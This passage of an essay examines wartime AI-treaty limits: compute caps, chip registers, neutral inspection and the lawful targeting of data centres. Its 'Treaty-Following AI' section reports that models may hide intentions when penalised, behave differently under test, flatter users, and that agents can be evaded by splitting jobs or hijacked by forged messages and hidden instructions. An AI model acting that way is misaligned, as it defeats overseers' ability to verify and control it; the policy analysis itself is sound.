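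- Any exchange of fire between the two states pauses all large training runs in both for thirty days.
- The full wartime limits start only if there is fighting on at least ten of those days, or if one state is blockading the other or occupying its territory when the thirty days end.
- Pauses caused by brief clashes add up to no more than sixty days in a year.

A thirty-day pause would slow a months-long training run without ruining it, and a state that wanted a longer pause would have to keep fighting. The pause would also cover the first weeks of a real war, which a high threshold on its own would leave unregulated. The figures are guesses, and military planners would need to test them against past border clashes. In June 2020, for example, Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in the Galwan Valley, mostly with clubs and stones, and at least twenty-four died. If China had fought a major AI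 power in the same way, "exchange of fire" might not have covered it, so "use of force causing death or serious injury" would be better wording.

The drafters could also penalise the state that started the clash by keeping it under the limits for longer than its rival. This seems fair, but someone would have to decide who started it. Each side usually blames the other after a border incident, and in the November draft the only judges would be the United States and China. A fixed maximum on pauses would not require that decision.

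## Stricter wartime limits on AI training and deployment

If a treaty's limits tightened automatically when two AI powers went to war, its drafters would have to decide which limits to change and by how much. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's two drafts are a useful starting point because they contain detailed peacetime rules on training runs, chips and inspections. The wartime versions below are only illustrations.

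### What war could change in the drafts

Both drafts ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The state must report any run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in advance, hand over the training code and give inspectors supervised access to the data. Smaller runs need no permission. Post-training, which means further training of a finished model, has a separate cap of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. This cap also covers any training of a model that existed before the agreement.

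The main cap, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, is low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues call near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. They count between 50 and 100 models above the cap by mid-2025. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, five times the cap. President Biden's earlier Executive Order 14110 covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a hundred times the cap, according to Gupta and Reddie.

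In a war, the limit on post-training may matter more than the limit on new models. A belligerent that obeyed the peacetime cap could not train a new leading model, but it could adapt an existing one. Developers have published the parameters of many large models, so nobody can stop an army from using them. The post-training cap of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP is about a thirtieth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, and probably allows enough training to specialise a model for planning air strikes or finding software flaws.

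| Rule | In peace, under the drafts | Possible wartime version |
|---|---|---|
| New models | Up to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Up to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP |
| Post-training | Up to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP per run | Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in total for each model |
| Exemptions | Safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medicine and other uses judged safe | Safety tests and medicine only, with a neutral inspector on site |
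| Chip registers | Updated every 90 days | Updated every 7 days |
| Moving chips | 14 days' notice, or notice as soon as practicable in an emergency | The same, but no later than 24 hours after an emergency move |
| Chip sales to belligerents | Normally approved | Stopped for both sides |

The wartime limit on post-training applies to the total compute used across all runs on a model, because the drafts do not specify whether successive runs add up. Otherwise, engineers could stay under the limit by splitting a large job into several small ones. Lowering any limit below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would achieve little, since the drafts leave clusters of up to sixteen H100 chips unmonitored, and a cluster of that size can perform that much computation in about a week.

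The exemption for self-driving vehicles should end because the same software could steer a military truck or an armed ground robot. Medicine is a harder case. Gupta and Reddie cite research in which AI built for drug discovery generated thousands of potentially lethal compounds, so even a medical run would need an inspector during a war.

The approval procedure also needs to change. Under the draft in If Anyone Builds It, a run between the two thresholds may go ahead if the inspectorate does not respond within 30 days. In wartime, no response should count as a refusal. The November 2025 draft requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, and either can refuse. If the two countries went to war, each could block every such run in the world, including one at a hospital in Brazil. This accidental freeze would punish states outside the war, so a wartime clause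 should transfer the approvals to neutral inspectors.

A chip embargo on both sides would fit the rule that neutral states must apply trade restrictions equally, but it would favour whichever side had more chips in stock or could make its own. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, while China has an emerging supply chain of its own.

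### Three days to reach the cap

Suppose a belligerent has 10,000 H100s. Each can perform up to 990 trillion operations per second, and a training run might use 40 per cent of that capacity.

10,000 × 990 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4 = 3.96 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second

10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (3.96 × 10<sup>18</sup>) ≈ 252,500 seconds, or 2.9 days

The same 10,000 chips would reach the post-training cap in seven hours and the reporting threshold in 42 minutes. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach the main cap in seven hours. The next table shows how much computation the 10,000 chips could do in the periods given in the drafts and in Finke's proposal.

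| Period | What it is for | Computation, as a multiple of the 10<sup>24</sup> cap |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Granting access for a short-notice inspection | 0.3 |
| 14 days | Notice before moving chips | 5 |
| 30 days | Silence that counts as approval | 10 |
| 90 days | Gap between chip registers | 31 |
| 4 months | Finke's notice of withdrawal | 41 |
| 12 months | Notice of withdrawal in MIRI's drafts | 125 |

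In four months the cluster could train a model with more than thirteen times the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. If wartime limits took effect only after a four-month notice period, the belligerent could finish training the model before the limits applied. A committee vote would be faster but still too slow. The committee that lists cultural property took about a month to act in Lebanon in 2026, and in a month the cluster could do ten times the computation that the cap allows for one run.

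The limits would therefore have to start automatically. Even a 48-hour wait for the director-general's finding would be long enough to complete two-thirds of a training run at the cap, so large runs should pause at the first exchange of fire.

Automatic limits would still not stop training on hidden chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would take 29 days to reach the peacetime cap but three days to reach a wartime cap of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. A lower cap is therefore easier to break in secret, although a model trained just past it would be weaker than one trained just past the peacetime cap.

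### Reviews and functions closed to AI

Training limits do not restrict how armies use the models they already have. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must review a new weapon before using it and again after a material change, but it is often unclear which software updates count as material. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, point out that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not define a "substantial" update. The directive also does not set how often reviewers should re-examine a model that keeps learning.

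A treaty could count an update as major if it used more than a set amount of computation or raised the model's error rate by a set margin. Moving a system to a new kind of terrain should count too, even if the software stays the same. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They add that a system whose training data covered the tropics can still fail there if engineers tested and adjusted it only in Europe.

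The treaty could also keep a register of functions that AI may not perform. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose two bans that could be its first entries. One would bar AI from making nuclear launch decisions, even under human supervision, and the other would bar it from giving orders to soldiers.

States would lose little by accepting the nuclear ban. In 2022, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for any nuclear launch, though the commitment did not mention AI that advises the human. The ban should also apply in peacetime, since a launch could start a war.

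The ban on giving orders is much harder to define. A navigation app gives a driver instructions, and few people would want to forbid that in an army. But an army would technically comply with the ban even if a tired officer approved everything the software recommended. The register would work better if it listed particular decisions, such as ordering an attack or sending soldiers into a building, and required an officer to record the reasons for each.

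Simmons-Edler and colleagues would leave testing standards to a voluntary international forum because AI changes too fast for a fixed treaty. That is sensible for test methods, but it would be a mistake for the register, because a government could withdraw from a voluntary forum on the first day of a war.

### Treaty-Following AI

Foreign inspectors are unlikely to get inside an enemy's command post. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests building compliance into the software instead. Governments would use AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) that follow instructions unless an action would breach a named treaty.

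The proposal addresses a difference between officials and machines. An official told to break a treaty may refuse, tell a journalist or worry about prosecution, whereas an agent built only to obey would do none of these. The article also cites experiments in which people became more dishonest when they delegated tasks to AI, and machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than human agents did.

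In the simplest version, the agent writes out its reasoning before it acts:

1. It looks for possible breaches of the treaty in its goal or its plan.
2. It finds the relevant provisions and considers the plausible ways to read them.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other international law or the rulings of the treaty's arbitrators.
4. It estimates the risk of a breach and compares this with the level of risk that the treaty accepts.
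5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and may suggest a lawful alternative.

Suppose the wartime limit on post-training is 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and an officer asks an agent to spend four times that on adapting a model to plan air strikes. The agent refuses and offers a smaller run. The officer then splits the job equally among five other agents. Each finds its share below the limit and goes ahead. To prevent this, the agents would need a shared record of all the training each model had received.

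An agent also needs a way to detect that a war has begun. If it relied on officials to tell it, they could keep it on the peacetime limits by denying that an armed conflict existed. It could instead rely on a digitally signed message from the treaty's director-general, and switch to the wartime limits whenever it lost contact. But an enemy could stop a rival's agents from working by forging the message or jamming the connection. The article lists forged certificates and malicious instructions hidden in data among the ways to hijack an agent, so armies would have good reason to resist this design.

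AI already handles legal texts fairly well. In the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock trial in international law, anonymous AI-written submissions received average to superior scores, although judges found their legal analysis weak. More troublingly, the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that the models they tested could describe the correct method for identifying customary law but had not used it to reach their answers. An agent's written reasoning may therefore be a poor guide to why it acted.

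Training can make this worse. Penalising a model for writing down bad intentions may only teach it to hide them, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Models tend to tell users what they want to hear, so in a war, when facts are uncertain, an agent might assume whatever facts would make its government's plan lawful.

The article's practical reply is that the parties could test the agents on many cases until everyone accepted the answers, much as people judge a court by the consistency of its rulings without knowing what the judges are thinking. But each side would have to be sure that its rival was using the tested agents. A defence ministry could install a retrained copy overnight, and only someone with access to its networks would notice. The article suggests that treaty-following agents might reduce the need for intrusive inspections, but checking the agents could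 be just as intrusive.

Responsibility for an AI agent's acts is easier to settle. The article advises against making agents legal persons and would attribute their acts to the state that deploys them. A treaty should say this explicitly and name the agents it covers, because a sophisticated agent might otherwise conclude that the treaty binds only states.

Treaty-following agents would be most useful to a government that wanted to comply but feared mistakes or disobedient officials. They would do little to restrain a government that had decided to break the treaty.

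### Inspection during war in Ukraine and Iran

MIRI's drafts depend mainly on outside checks, including resident inspectors, cameras, power measurements and short-notice visits. Many of these methods come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has tried to keep working through wars in Ukraine and Iran.

Russian troops seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in March 2022. The IAEA twice lost the data feed from its monitoring equipment there that spring. Its staff reached the plant on 1 September, and the agency kept a small team there for years afterwards, bringing in replacements across the front line. The team reported on shelling, power cuts and the state of the reactors, but the Russian occupiers delayed or refused access to some areas. In December 2024 a drone hit one of the agency's vehicles during a change of staff.

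Access probably continued because both sides gained from it. Neither wanted a radioactive leak. Ukraine also wanted independent witnesses at a plant it still legally owned, and Russia could point to the team as a sign that it was running the plant responsibly.

Inspectors lost most of their access in Iran. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported on 19 November that inspectors had not returned to the sites bombed by Israel and the United States in June 2025. The only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

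Iran blames the attacks for disrupting inspections. Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026), from Iranian state media, reports that in September Iran called normal inspections under continuing aggression "materially impracticable". Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that by November Iran was also refusing to discuss monitoring while it faced military threats. Iran's ambassador to the agency argued that critics were blaming the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

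In October, IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the UN Security Council that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). By November, the agency was asking only for "incremental steps" (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

Iran's argument is reasonable for the weeks of bombing, but weaker for the eight months between the twelve-day war of June 2025 and the war that began on 28 February 2026. A better explanation may be that inspectors would reveal what had survived, and so help Iran's enemies choose their next targets. Iran has cited an American offer of rewards for nuclear information as one of its reasons.

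In a war between AI powers, a data centre would probably resemble the bombed Iranian sites more than Zaporizhzhia, because the host state would want to hide what was still working. The gap in the IAEA's knowledge of Iran's programme is now about 18 months. Inspectors who return may still be able to find and weigh the uranium, but a trained model is a set of files that engineers can copy and move. In a gap of that length, 10,000 H100s could also perform almost 190 times the computation that the cap allows for one run.

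Several of the drafts' inspection rules would fail in wartime. The drafts suggest placing large chip clusters within twelve hours' travel of an airport with scheduled international flights, but airports close in wars. In the November draft, a short-notice inspection needs the consent of both the United States and China, so either could block a visit to its own territory. That draft also allows foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities, where a belligerent would be most likely to train a prohibited model.

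Neutral inspectors should therefore already live near the largest data centres when a war begins. If they have to leave, the chips should be switched off. Both drafts already require operators to switch off hardware that inspectors cannot adequately check, but they rely on inspectors or other approved methods to confirm that it stays off. Satellites could do some of this checking by measuring heat from large sites. The November draft also mentions chips that its council could disable remotely. Scher and colleagues think secure versions are probably two to five years away, and a council made up of the two belligerents would be unlikely to agree to use them.

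### When a data centre becomes a lawful target

Inspectors at a data centre might be working in a building that the enemy is entitled to attack. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

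Simmons-Edler and colleagues consider it unclear how this applies to models, data and computers that serve both civilians and armies, and want a treaty to define the boundary. Some cases are clearer than others:

- A data centre running software that selects targets for current air strikes is a lawful target.
- A data centre training a model for the army probably is too, because "purpose" includes intended future use. The attacker would still need to expect a definite advantage, which is more than a hope of slowing the enemy's research.
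- A university laboratory whose published model an army has downloaded is not a target for that reason alone, because bombing the laboratory would not remove the army's copy.

They also worry that individual researchers could become lawful targets, but under existing law civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Publishing a general-purpose model does not meet that standard, though an engineer who adjusts a targeting model during an operation might.

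Many commercial data centres have both military and civilian customers. If an army rents some of the servers, the whole building may become a military objective, though an attacker must still weigh the harm to hospitals and other civilian users. Under the drafts, states should avoid keeping AI chips in the same facilities as other computers, because separation makes inspection easier. Separation would also protect civilians, so a wartime clause should at least forbid military AI work in buildings that host essential civilian services.

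In a war between the United States and China, the chip registers would also give each side a regularly updated list of the other's targets. The registers list the location, type and number of chips in every large cluster, and the November draft requires the technical staff to pass all their information to both governments. Their intelligence services probably know the largest sites already, but the registers would add smaller ones and show which sites had survived an attack. Both governments would therefore be tempted to stop reporting. During a war, a neutral secretariat should hold the registers and tell each side only whether the other was complying.

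Inspectors are civilians, so an attacker must count the expected harm to them when judging whether an attack would be proportionate. Their presence does not make a military objective immune from attack, and the host may not keep them there to deter one. Cameras and sensors are civilian equipment as long as they are used only to check compliance. If their data reached the enemy's armed forces, the host would have a strong reason to disconnect them.

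The treaty could offer belligerents protection from attack in return for accepting inspectors. If a belligerent switched off a large data centre and let a neutral team seal it, the enemy could promise not to attack it while the seals held. This would resemble enhanced protection for monuments, where the holder gives up military use. The owner would still have its chips after the war, and the enemy could confirm fairly easily that the building was using little power.

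### The case for tighter limits

War pressures developers to train quickly and test less, which makes them more likely to lose control of a very capable model. A limit that binds both belligerents would also ease that pressure, since each side rushes mainly because the other might be rushing too.

A belligerent would give up only new large models, and so would its enemy. Both could still use existing models for logistics, translation and intelligence, and train the small models that guide drones.

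A fixed cap also loosens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After a two-year war, a run at the peacetime cap would produce a model that would have needed 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at the start. To hold ability constant, the cap would have to follow this formula:

cap after *t* years of war = 10<sup>24</sup> ÷ 3<sup>*t*</sup>

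After four years it would be about 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, close to the smallest run that would be monitored under the drafts. Scher and colleagues add that progress is sometimes much faster than this average. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold. A threefold yearly reduction may therefore be too slow. The drafts also ban research that makes training more efficient, but inspectors would struggle to monitor a belligerent's scientists. Part of the effect of a lower wartime cap would therefore be to keep the original limit from weakening.

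### Objections and replies

A rival outside the treaty could train AI freely while a belligerent inside it had to stop, much as Russia could lay mines while Ukraine was bound not to. The drafts address this by denying AI chips to states that stay out. That would work against most countries, because few companies can make advanced chips, but less well against a state that had stockpiled many before the war. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States and China both stopped, the next country would need a couple of years to catch up. A pause of a few months would therefore be fairly safe, but a four-year freeze would need regular review.

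Self-defence is a more serious objection. A government facing defeat may believe that a larger model would find flaws in the enemy's networks or produce better plans, and it could be right. An express clause can answer the legal argument, but the government could still ignore it. The best reply is that the attacked state also benefits when the aggressor stops training, especially if the aggressor started with more chips. That reply is convincing only if inspectors can show that the aggressor has stopped, so the case for tighter limits depends heavily on neutral inspection.

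Gupta and Reddie object that computation is the wrong thing to limit. For example, *Zhousidun*, a Chinese-made collection of images, is meant to train software that finds the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers. Such software needs far less computation than any of the drafts' caps would allow. Gupta and Reddie also warn that limits tied to no particular harm are easy to bargain away. The United States issued broad controls on AI chips and models in January 2025, announced within four months that it would rescind them, and by December had approved sales of advanced chips to selected Chinese customers.

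Capability limits would restrict AI systems based on what they can do. Testers would check, for instance, whether a model can write a working cyberattack in a sealed environment, not merely whether it knows about hacking. This is a better way to identify dangerous military software than FLOP limits, but as Scher and colleagues recognise, nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it, so a test may come too late. A treaty could use FLOP limits to restrict which models developers may train, and capability tests to restrict which ones armies may use.

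The last objection is that a freeze aimed at armies would also harm civilians. Because military and civilian AI use the same chips, a freeze could hold up medical research in both belligerent countries for as long as the war lasts. Supervised exemptions would help, but a belligerent has a reason to present military work as medicine. Doctors and scientists could instead train their models in a neutral country, where inspectors can work safely and neither army controls the building. The belligerents would then have to let patient data leave the country during a war, and some would refuse.
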